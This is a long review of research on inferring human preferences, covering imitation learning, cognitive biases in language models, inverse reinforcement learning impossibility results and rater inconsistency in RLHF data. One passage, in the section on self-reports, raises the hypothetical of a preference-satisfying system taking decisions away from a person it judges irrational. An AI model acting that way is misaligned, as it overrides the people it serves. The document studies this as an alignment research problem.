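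A model that learns from written explanations will inherit these gaps. A video of the operation would supply the missing actions but not most of the decisions, because it shows only what the surgeon did and not what she would have done if the patient had been bleeding. Collecting explanations from several experts helps if they forget different steps, but it does not recover a step that everyone in the profession has stopped noticing. A model may discover the missing step by trial and error if a program can check the result, but no program can check, for example, whether a letter to a grieving client was tactful.

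### Cues that predict an action without causing it

Even a complete recording may not show which part of a situation prompted the person to act. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine give the example of a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that sees both the road and the dashboard can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. When it drives, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. An imitator that cannot see the dashboard drives better because it must learn from the road.

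The researchers reproduced the problem in video games by adding the player's previous action to what the imitator could see. The imitators still predicted the expert's moves well on recorded games, but played worse. More recordings of the same kind would not expose the fault, because the misleading cue accompanies the action in all of them. To correct it, the researchers consider many hypotheses about which inputs matter, then test them by letting the system act or by asking the expert what she would do in particular situations.

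Self-knowledge could sometimes supply this information with less effort. If a driver says that she brakes for pedestrians, the developer can hide the dashboard from the system. The renters studied by Morris and colleagues could often have given such help, but the shoppers who examined the stockings would have misled the developer by citing the knit instead of the position. Asking what a person would do in a new situation is safer than asking why, because she can answer correctly without knowing her reasons.

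### Cognitive biases in language models

Language models also show many of the biases that psychologists have documented in people. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, using 30,000 pairs of nearly identical prompts. In one pair, a marketing manager must decide what percentage of a resource to allocate to a new service. The second version first asks whether she intends to allocate more than 87%. If the model chooses a higher percentage in the second version, it shows anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number mentioned earlier. Each bias appeared in at least some of the models.

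*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models for eight biases and found behaviour consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. It was not designed to find out where the biases come from.

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) investigates where models' biases come from by comparing pretrained models with versions trained further on instructions or human feedback. The biases studied include the certainty effect and belief bias. In the certainty effect, people often prefer a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable instead of whether it follows. Each bias score is the difference between how often a model gives the expected answer with the feature that triggers the bias and how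 often it does so without it. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 is the maximum.

| Bias | GPT-3: DaVinci to DaVinci-003 | T5 to Flan-T5 | Mistral to Mistral-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 to 0.67 | 0.09 to 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 to 0.21 | −0.03 to 0.50 | 0.01 to 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 to 0.65 | 0.03 to 0.39 | 0.05 to 0.31 |

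These scores rose in every family after the further training, although the results for a third bias were mixed. The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers took the tuned models' answers from the text those models wrote, but inferred the pretrained models' answers from the probabilities of a fixed set of replies. A score near zero can also mean that a model did not understand the task. A model that answers logic questions at random will show no belief bias, and may begin to show it only once it can follow the argument.

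A later experiment by some of the same researchers suggests that the biases originate in pretraining. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) finetuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, using three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 biases in the resulting models. Finetuned models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than those trained on the same instruction data. We would expect the opposite if the instruction data caused the biases.

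The researchers measured the resemblance with a silhouette score, which ranges from −1 to 1 and rises as models become more similar to their own group than to the other. Grouping by pretrained model gave 0.104, grouping by instruction data gave 0.028, and random grouping gave 0.014. Even 0.104 is low, so the groups were not tightly separated. In a more detailed comparison, however, an algorithm that sorted the models without information about their origin separated them by pretrained model with only two exceptions. The same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had tuned.

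These two studies are compatible because pretraining may give a model a disposition that becomes visible only after instruction training. The 2025 paper interprets its results this way. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as training text, so a bias that follows the pretrained model need not come from anything people wrote.

Studies of moral dilemmas provide evidence that further training can be the source of a model's biases. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared language models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the chat version of Llama 3.1. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they endorsed doing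 nothing more often. In a second experiment, with 474 people, the models again showed a stronger omission bias. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no", which people did not, so rewording a question could reverse the models' advice. Both biases reappeared in a third experiment with everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

Cheung and colleagues then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for chat showed both biases, but the version with only pretraining did not. Neither did Centaur, a version tuned on data from psychology experiments. Maier told Dolan that training a chatbot on what the company and its users considered good behaviour had induced the biases. But a pretrained model may also show no consistent bias because it barely follows the dilemma.

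### Whether a human-like bias is inherited

When a model repeats a popular misconception, there is strong evidence that it learned the error from people, because its false answers match particular things that people write. The resemblance is much weaker evidence when the model shares a general tendency with people, such as omission bias or belief bias.

A model's answer can depend on how the options are labelled rather than what they mean. People tend to agree with whatever a survey question proposes, so a model that inherited this bias should favour "yes". *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested an older generation of models for this tendency and found a bias towards "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could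 change models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments could not be upheld.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, broke down the "no" bias in newer models. A model may answer "no" because of the verdict, the word itself or its place in the list of options. Huang separated these by asking whether the model approved or opposed, reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels. The study tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The word accounted for −0.70 and the position for −0.21, and the model had no clear bias towards either verdict.

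GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the opposite problem. It scored only −0.08 on the ordinary test, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42 when the word and position were balanced. Every configuration had at least one measurable bias of this kind, though Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning had only small ones. Sonnet 4.5 had no reluctance to approve of things, so it can't have inherited one from humans. Its position errors also differ from a simple human habit, because the preferred position varied between model families and changed within a model when the labels changed.

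A model can also acquire a human-like bias without copying it from people. A model trained only on sound arguments with true conclusions could still learn to treat a believable conclusion as a sign that an argument is valid, because the two would always occur together in its data. It would then show belief bias although nobody had demonstrated it, just as the imitator learned to brake for a light that no driver had ever braked for. People may judge arguments by their conclusions for similar reasons.

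Omission bias also has at least two possible sources. Raters may share the bias and so prefer answers that advise against action, and the model then learns it from their preference data. Or a developer may train a model to avoid causing harm, and the model may apply this caution to dilemmas where doing nothing is more harmful. Cheung and colleagues compared finished models, so their results do not separate these explanations. Centaur is somewhat at odds with simple imitation, since it learned from people's choices in experiments and did not show the bias. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior* reports that Centaur matches human behaviour better than ordinary assistant models do, so a model that is more similar to people does not always have a stronger bias.

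The trend across models does not settle the matter either. In *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026), Bini, Cong and colleagues asked GPT-4-era models about preferences, such as choices between gambles, and beliefs, such as judgments of probability. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for the older Claude 2. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for the older Gemini 1.0 Pro. Bini and colleagues conjecture that RLHF made the preferences more human and that more data and computing power made the beliefs more accurate, but they did not test this. *CogBias* (2026), a set of tests for bias, has a separate family for biases it attributes to training methods such as RLHF, but this classification does not establish their cause.

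The best test of inheritance is to change the human data and leave everything else the same. Horter and colleagues came close to this with preference data. They took pairs of answers in which one reflected a known bias, and marked the biased answer as preferred in three-quarters of the pairs. A Mistral model gave the unbiased answer 42.4% of the time before this training and 1.8% afterwards. When trained instead on equal numbers of biased and unbiased preferences, it gave the unbiased answer 47.9% of the time. Only the proportion of biased labels differed between the two training sets, so the labels must have caused the gap in results. However, the researchers simulated the biased raters, so the experiment shows that a model can inherit a bias this way but doesn't establish that any commercial model has.

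The equivalent experiment for imitation would pretrain two identical models on texts that differed only in how often writers showed the bias. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining the same model on different texts but rejected it as too costly. A cheaper test would compare topics, since people show a bias more on some than on others. If a model inherited the bias from its training text, it should make the most errors on the topics where writers make the most. An independent cause, such as a tendency to produce the word "no", should have much the same effect whatever people wrote about the topic.

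## Why behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants

A system cannot tell from a person's behaviour alone which parts of it were mistakes. This limits inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what a person wants from what they do. A system that knew what the person wanted could pursue it without repeating the mistakes an imitator would copy, but it would first have to identify those mistakes.

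### One behaviour, many explanations

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone does not reveal what a person wants. They split a person into two parts. The reward function R describes what the person wants, and the planner p turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, habits, false beliefs and biases. The resulting behaviour, called the policy, is π = p(R). An observer tries to recover R from π, but different planners can produce the same policy from different rewards, much as 3 × 4 and 2 × 6 both make 12.

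Suppose a man says he wants to diet but eats cake every night. All of these explanations fit:

| Explanation | What he wants (reward) | How he acts on it (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | Cake more than weight loss | Chooses what he wants most |
| Impulsive dieter | Weight loss more than cake | Gives too much weight to immediate pleasure |
| Misinformed dieter | Weight loss more than cake | Plans well, but thinks the cake is low in calories |
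| Perverse dieter | To avoid cake above all | Always chooses what he wants least |
| Creature of habit | Nothing in particular | Eats cake at night whatever he wants |

How to help someone who eats cake depends on why they eat it. An assistant might order more for a person who loves cake, keep it out of the kitchen of a dieter who eats it on impulse, and tell a dieter who underestimates its calories how many it contains.

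Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour does not rule out any reward function, using cases that nobody would seriously propose, such as a person who is perfectly perverse or has no wants at all. Whatever the impulsive dieter is supposed to want, there is a possible planner that produces his behaviour regardless. The paper also shows that every explanation has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. If we reverse everything the dieter wants and give him a planner that reverses his wants again before he acts, he wants to gain weight but behaves exactly as before in every situation.

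If a man eats cake at night but says he wants to diet, watching him for longer does not settle what he wants. He might throw out the leftover cake every Monday morning and pay for a gym, which most people would take as a sign that he wants to diet. But a rational man who enjoys eating cake at night and throwing it away on Mondays would do the same. Even saying that he wants to diet is an action, and he may do it because he likes how it sounds. Armstrong and Mindermann's result does not depend on a shortage of data, because they assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

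Inverse reinforcement learning has other, less serious ambiguities. Doubling every reward leaves the person's ranking of options unchanged. Others disappear if the observer can watch someone who plans perfectly in enough different environments. Economists who study decisions over time have a related problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that choices do not determine a person's rewards, beliefs and patience all at once. Someone who gained five points on entering the kitchen and lost five on leaving it would, if we ignore discounting, plan much as if the points did not exist. Researchers therefore have to take something as known. If they assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, they can use her choices to estimate her beliefs.

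A system with no information about the reward also cannot rule out a large loss by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about corrupted reward signals, which shows that however the system behaves, some possible reward makes its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this preference does not rule out the perverse dieter, even though he seems needlessly complicated.

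Complexity here means the length of the shortest computer program that describes a thing. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces all of a man's behaviour is a million characters long. Any planner and reward that explain his behaviour can also generate it, so describing them must take at least about a million characters. One possible explanation is that he acts purely from habit. His planner is then just a list of what he does, and his reward is zero everywhere, so describing them takes hardly more than a million characters.

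The same trick works for an extreme version of the rational cake-lover, who gets one point for doing whatever the man actually does and zero for anything else. His planner only has to pick the action with the most points. Reversing both the points and the planner gives an extreme version of the perverse dieter and makes the explanation only a few characters longer. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible explanation.

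The true explanation is probably longer, because it must reproduce the same behaviour and also record which actions were errors, and by how much. For example, Armstrong and Mindermann note that anchoring affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. A full account of someone's biases would have to include many such details. That the true explanation is longer is a conjecture, which they support by citing the complexity of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of rationality.

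The argument holds even without the conjecture, because the true explanation and its mirror image have almost the same length. So simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language. Someone could design a language that gives the true explanation a one-character name, but they would already need to know that explanation. Including the program's running time in the measure of simplicity does not remove the problem, and requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out only the most extreme explanations.

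Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to assume something about what people want or how they plan, because observation alone cannot supply it. Examples of such normative assumptions are "people usually choose what is better for them" and "a choice that someone regrets the next morning was a mistake." Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is. A normative assumption may be entirely reasonable, and they hope that a few weak ones, combined with enough data, will suffice.

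### The same problem in the Boltzmann model

The Boltzmann model describes the planner with a single number, β. If someone picks A over B 73% of the time, an observer learns only that β multiplied by the difference in reward is about 1. The person may have a mild preference and follow it fairly reliably (a difference of 1 with β = 1), or have a strong preference and choose carelessly (a difference of 10 with β = 0.1).

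This does little harm if β is the same for all of the person's choices. A wrong positive value stretches or shrinks every reward difference by the same factor, so the ranking of the options stays the same. The error matters more when β varies between choices. Suppose a rater picks one medical answer over another 73% of the time, and one greeting over another 95% of the time. A developer who assumes a single β will conclude that the difference between the greetings matters about three times as much to the rater. But the medical difference may matter more to her and be harder to judge.

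Horter and colleagues' method lowers β, which represents the rater's reliability, for suspect ratings. They describe earlier methods that vary β with the rater's expertise or the type of feedback. To measure β separately from the reward, a developer needs some questions on which the true reward difference is already known, and must then assume that the rater is equally reliable on the other questions.

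Say a dieter picks fruit over cake 73% of the time when he orders groceries on Sundays, but picks cake 95% of the time after dinner. If each food has one fixed reward, the Boltzmann model cannot fit both habits with positive values of β. If fruit is worth 1 more than cake to him, β is 1 on Sundays and about −2.9 after dinner, which means he reliably acts against his own wishes at night. If cake is worth 1 more, β is −1 on Sundays and about 2.9 after dinner, which means his grocery order is the mistake. A developer who allows only positive values of β must conclude instead that his wants change between Sunday and the evening.

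The choices fit all three accounts equally well, so even the standard rule that β is positive is a normative assumption, though a mild one.

### Whether people can say what they want

Asking the man helps to choose between these accounts only if the observer assumes something about how people come to give such answers. Suppose the observer considers just the rational cake-lover and the impulsive dieter, and thinks them equally likely. If 90% of impulsive dieters say they want to diet and only 10% of cake-lovers do, hearing the man say it raises the probability that he is an impulsive dieter from 50% to 90%. If social pressure leads 60% of cake-lovers to say the same thing, the probability rises only to 60%. To estimate those percentages, the observer would need a group of people whose wants he or she already knew.

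Armstrong and Mindermann also doubt that people's views of their own rationality are stable enough to use. They cite research in which people's stated values changed with the order of the questions. In another study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side. An observer who relied on self-reports would have to decide which reports to believe, and choosing the calm and well-informed ones requires a further normative assumption.

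This objection is weaker where people accurately report what they weighed. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, renters' accounts of what they had weighed agreed closely with the weights fitted to their choices. Two badly wrong measures would be unlikely to agree so closely, although fitting the weights already assumes that people tend to choose what they want. The objection remains strong for influences that people do not notice.

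If the reports are mistaken, a system that relies on them will treat real wants as errors. Suppose the man has come to believe he ought to diet, but would decide on reflection that his nightly cake is worth the extra weight. The system would count every slice as a lapse, and with each slice it would assign a higher probability to his being impulsive. It might also act on this conclusion, since Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system trying to satisfy an irrational person's wants can have a reason to take decisions away from him.

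Researchers could also misjudge people's biases when they test an algorithm that infers what people want from their behaviour. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) considers collecting people's behaviour along with their statements of what they want, then checking whether an algorithm can infer the statements from the behaviour. If researchers were wrong about the biases in those statements, this test would not reveal their error. Chan, Critch and Dragan therefore used simulated people, whose rewards they had set themselves.

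### How people infer each other's wants

Every day, people work out what others want, usually from their behaviour and often correctly. This is hard to explain if Armstrong and Mindermann are right that it is impossible.

Armstrong replies with an example from poker, in which Alice matches Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want his money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose. An observer could find out by watching how she responds when he flirts, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. *Figuring out what Alice wants* argues that this only works because the observer already assumes a great deal about people. In theory, an agent could want Bob's affection but act in every situation like someone who wanted his money. We dismiss this possibility because we assume no human is like that, and we did not learn that assumption from Alice's behaviour.

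Armstrong calls the problem of inferring what people want from their behaviour "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". People make similar assumptions about one another, and largely agree about when someone is angry or too drunk to think clearly. He proposes extracting these shared assumptions and building them into the system. But the agreement has limits, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

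A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the assumptions are as hard to identify as the wants, since researchers would have to infer both from behaviour. Armstrong agreed that the task is no easier, but thought it could be solved by looking inside the person. One version of Alice might calculate the odds from her cards, and another might judge Bob's confidence and bet when she expected to lose. Both could make the same bet, but an observer who could read their thoughts would see that their reasons differed. The impossibility result does not cover this case, because it concerns what people do and not how they decide to do it.

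Reading what a person wants directly from their brain is still a distant prospect. One objection is that neuroscience cannot yet identify a person's mental models, and that someone would still have to decide which brain activity counts as wanting. An observer can also repeat a mistaken assumption that many people share. For example, if most people mistake shyness for dislike, a system that has learned to read people as they do will too.

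### Building known biases into the model

Some researchers supply the missing assumptions by describing particular biases in advance. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of a reward falls steeply over the first short delay and more slowly after that. One simple version divides the value by 1 plus the delay in days. A payment of $110 tomorrow is then worth $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. If both payments are delayed by another thirty days, the $100 is worth about $3.20 today and the $110 about $3.40, so the same person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day, the $100 is available immediately and he prefers it again.

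The researchers applied this to a simulated person walking to dinner in a small town with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A "naive" walker sets off for the café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and gives in. A "sophisticated" walker foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid it. The algorithm calculates the probability of many combinations of wants, beliefs, discounting and random error, given the route.

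In one test, the walker ate doughnuts on two evenings out of three. A model without hyperbolic discounting inferred that he preferred doughnuts and treated the visit to the café as noise. The full model put the probability that he preferred the café at only 0.59, but this rose when the researchers set the algorithm to assume less random error. The model can therefore infer, as many people would about the dieter, that someone can often choose a thing he wants less.

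Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to explain similar routes. Like the model, they gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the walker gave in to temptation or deliberately avoided it. This shows that the model makes some of the same assumptions as ordinary observers. It doesn't show that the observers are right, because the walker was a drawing on a map and had no real preferences to compare with their explanations.

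Designers can add other biases in the same way. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) models people who plan with a simplified picture of their surroundings because they attend to only part of them. The method estimates which attentional biases would make the observed actions most probable. The paper gives only preliminary answers about when those biases can be identified and how much data that takes.

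### Learning the bias from data

A designer can only build in biases that somebody has already recognised. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to avoid this limit by training a neural network to act as the planner. They still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. They also needed either to know what the person wanted in some of the tasks or to assume that the person planned fairly well.

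The researchers tested the method on simulated people in random mazes with seven squares that added or subtracted points. Some of these people were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some were prone to temptation. Half of them also made random errors. They inferred each person's reward, planned the best route for that reward, and measured how many of the available points the route earned.

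Learning the bias worked better than assuming it. Networks trained to assume perfect planning earned 67% of the points on average, and those trained to assume Boltzmann choice earned 80%. The network that learned the bias from tasks with known rewards earned about 90%, and the one that learned it starting from near-perfect planning earned about 86%.

Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because a neural network plans imprecisely. When the simulated person planned perfectly, a conventional algorithm that planned exactly recovered 98% of the points, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. The exact algorithm also did better on all five kinds of bias when the person made no random errors, even though it wrongly assumed near-perfect planning. It did much worse on most of the simulated people who made random errors, and in some cases recovered only 9% of the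 points. The learned planners were therefore more dependable, but their imprecision cancelled much of the benefit of learning the bias. Better networks might reduce this loss, and the 2019 figures are weak evidence of how well a current one would do.

One comparison illustrated the impossibility result. The researchers removed the near-perfect starting point, so the network had to learn the planner and the reward together with nothing to favour sensible combinations. For people who planned perfectly, this version predicted 72% of their moves in new mazes, compared with 64% for the version with the starting point. But acting on the reward it inferred earned under 3% of the available points, compared with 88% for the other version. A developer who chose between systems only by their predictions would have picked this one, even though it had learned almost nothing useful about what people wanted.

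### What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Chan and colleagues found, contrary to their expectation, that a biased person can be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one if the observer knows about the bias. In their example of a car merging into traffic, a driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whether or not she likes to go fast, so an observer learns little about her preference. A short-sighted driver tries to overtake at once if she likes speed and stays in her lane if she doesn't.

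The researchers measured the difference with four possible rewards. When the driver planned seven steps ahead, the observer could do little better than guess among all four. When she planned only three steps ahead, her behaviour was as informative as ruling out two of the four. In other simulations, all but one of the biases they tested improved the inference at some strength. This gives researchers a reason to study biases even when they cannot remove them.

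The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues treated biased people as if they followed the Boltzmann model, the inferred reward was sometimes worse than the observer's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further away. An observer using the Boltzmann model assumes she considered both and concludes that the distant reward is not worth much more to her.

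In many cases, knowing the type of bias was enough for the observer to do better than with the Boltzmann model, even when it was wrong about the bias's strength. Assuming a slightly different kind of short-sightedness from the real one also worked better than assuming none. If this holds for real people, psychologists could help by identifying which biases affect a task, without measuring them precisely in each person.

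Researchers still disagree about how precise the model must be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved that in the worst case an almost perfect model can lead the observer to infer a badly wrong reward. In their example, the person departs from the model only slightly, but in exactly the actions the observer happens to record. They consider this unlikely in practice.

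They also proved that the average error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model, provided that people respond to rewards in a regular way. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making the chocolate better must never lead them to choose vanilla. This condition can fail even in simple navigation problems. The guarantee can also be weak. For people with false beliefs about the effects of their actions, the bound includes the factor 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the weight given to a reward one step in the future. At γ = 0.99, that factor is 10,000.

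Their experiments were more encouraging than the bound. Ten people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad, and many crashed because they misjudged gravity. An algorithm estimated the pad's location from their play. As the researchers made its model of the players more accurate, the estimate steadily improved, with no sign that a small modelling error could cause a large mistake. However, the players' goal was known because the researchers had set it. The proofs also assume that the correct model would identify a single true reward, but whether people have one true set of values is disputed.

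Skalse and Abate (2024) were more pessimistic, concluding in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) set out to describe exactly which errors each common model can tolerate. These results are compatible with those of Hong and colleagues, who assume that the worst cases don't occur. A developer relying on the more optimistic result would need evidence that people meet its conditions in the task at hand.

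### Testing people instead of watching them

An observer could also change a person's situation to see how they respond. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this would reveal a bias. In its simulation, a user repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail, and gradually learns which are best. The observer sees the choices but not the results.

Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 60% of the time, and a biased customer remembers half of the bad meals as good. She will believe that 80% of the meals are good. An unbiased customer at a restaurant where 80% of the meals really are good would be equally likely to make any given choice. Biechy and colleagues proved that an observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two customers apart, and statistical classifiers trained on simulated choices did no better than chance. This observer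 doesn't know how often the meals are good, whereas the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's result knows the world perfectly. Recording how the choices turned out might therefore reveal some bias.

An experiment can also reveal confirmation bias, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes a user's favourite option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user gives it up, while a strongly biased one explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In the simulations, 16 to 27 rounds were enough to tell the two kinds of user apart fairly reliably. The test may not work for a fixed bias, where the user misremembers a constant share of results regardless of what she believes.

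The researchers do not recommend using this test on real people, saying that sixteen failures in a row would drive users away and that no system should fabricate results. The method also works only because the observer considers just two kinds of user. Someone who kept going to a failing restaurant because her brother owned it would look biased, even though she knew exactly how bad the food was.

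## Whether raters' answers record preferences

In RLHF, developers ask people which output they prefer instead of inferring their preferences from their behaviour. This avoids some of the guesswork of inverse reinforcement learning if raters have a preference and their answers record it. Researchers have tested this assumption by secretly swapping raters' choices, comparing the scores a rater gave the same item on different occasions, and changing the question.

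### Swapping a rater's choice

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the choice blindness experiments on faces and moral opinions to people who rate AI answers. Wu recruited 50 paid participants through the website Prolific. For each of 20 requests from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, they read two AI answers side by side and picked the better one. For ten of the 20 choices, Wu then showed them a single answer on a new page, told them they had picked it, and asked why. In four of those ten cases, it was the answer they had rejected. The page did not label the answer "A" or "B" or show the other one, so participants could notice the swap only by remembering what they had read.

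Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Eleven people accounted for all 18, and the other 39 missed all four of their swaps.

One request was for an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star". A participant chose the answer that explained how people came to associate the Devil with Venus, which shines brightly in the morning. The next page showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this answer as specific and accurate, and said they had chosen it for its claim about brightness, which did not appear in the answer they had actually chosen.

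Two AI judges read each explanation and counted a swap as detected only if the participant said outright that the displayed answer was not the one they had selected. Criticizing the answer did not count. The judges agreed in every case, and the task was simple enough that using AI for it is a minor concern. But the rule misses anyone who noticed and kept quiet. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not reported any swap described the trick. Including them, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness.

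The swap came after the participant chose, so these results show that people keep poor track of their choices, not that they choose arbitrarily. The explanations suggest that many choices had a basis. When AI judges compared each explanation with both answers, 69 of the 200 matched the answer the participant originally chose, although it was no longer on the screen. Only 42 matched the swapped answer, and 71 were too vague to match either. Many participants evidently remembered something about the answer they preferred, even though they missed the swap. These classifications are less certain than the count of detections. A second group of AI judges changed 13 of them, and Wu wants people to check a sample.

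Other evidence suggests that many of the choices were close. Participants agreed with the preferences already recorded in the dataset only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. People may easily lose track of a choice they barely cared about.

Nobody swaps answers in ordinary rating work, so the 91% of swaps that went unnoticed doesn't measure how often preference data is wrong. The finding matters more when developers ask raters to confirm or explain their choices. If a rater clicked the wrong button, she might well defend the answer she had meant to reject, and her explanation would make the mistake look like a real preference.

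This is a small study by a single author. Wu estimates that people miss 86% to 94% of swaps, but that range treats all 200 swaps as independent. Each person contributed four swaps, and a few people made all the detections, so the real uncertainty is larger. Professional raters may also differ from Prolific workers, and many rating platforms keep both answers on screen, which would make a swap much easier to spot.

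### Scoring the same thing twice

A rater with a settled preference should give much the same answer when the same question comes up again. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this consistency in two existing datasets, using pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. In PRISM, people talk to AI models and score the replies. In PluriHarms, people score requests to an AI from 0 to 100 for how harmful they are. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

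Both figures include differences that may be reasonable. In 71 of the 136 PRISM pairs, either the prompts or the replies were not identical, so one reply may have been better. When the researchers used a much wider pool of PRISM pairs, the inconsistent share rose to 54.9%, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs they count. The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and in four of them one prompt was meant to be worse than the other. In one of those four, one prompt asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps about its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" cases, the rater gave the worse prompt a clearly higher score, as the researchers thought a rater should.

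The strongest evidence comes from 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person scored the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, at least 15 points apart. The average gap was 35 points. One rater saw a model answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100.

The researchers sorted these cases into four groups:

| Group | Cases | Example |
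|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The greeting scored 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, scored 87 and 54 |
| Measurement artefact, where the rater misread or misused the form | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's words, scored 47 and 1 |
| Real but unsettled view | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement, scored 63 and 85 |

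The reply about Kanye West could seem balanced or evasive, so the rater may have noticed a different quality on each reading.

These proportions describe only cases the researchers selected because the scores disagreed, so they do not show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. The researchers also relied on their own judgment to sort the cases, calling a case a non-attitude when they could not think of a preference someone might plausibly hold about the content. All 18 greetings and similar exchanges went into that group. Ghafouri and colleagues take the close match between type of content and group as support for their categories, but they had considered the type of content when sorting the cases.

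A rater could also have a steady opinion of the greeting but score it inconsistently. She might give it 50 one day because it is ordinary, and 100 another day because nothing is wrong with it. Choosing between two answers avoids this problem, so scores out of 100 may exaggerate how unstable people's choices are.

To test the effect of wording, the researchers used three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that they considered equivalent. Raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. Both prompts in one pair asked for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and one rater scored the first 100 and the second 0.

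Some of these differences would cancel out in a large group, and others would not. For a pair of prompts about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters gave the two versions scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same, at 48 and 49. For the reactor pair, raters as a group found one version more alarming, with averages of 80 and 65, and asking more people would not remove that gap. The gap is an error only if the two prompts are equivalent. A single researcher judged that they were, but a rater could reasonably see a difference between ignoring a reactor's alarms and suppressing its automatic shutdown.

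### What consistency tests detect

Most preference datasets do not allow even this check, because the same person rarely rates the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues want developers to include repeated questions from the start, and they describe four tests. For choices between two answers, a rater's score on the first three tests is the proportion of repeated questions on which she chooses the same answer again. Someone who clicks at random will score about 0.5. For ratings out of 100, the researchers suggest counting two ratings as the same if they are within about 15 points of each other.

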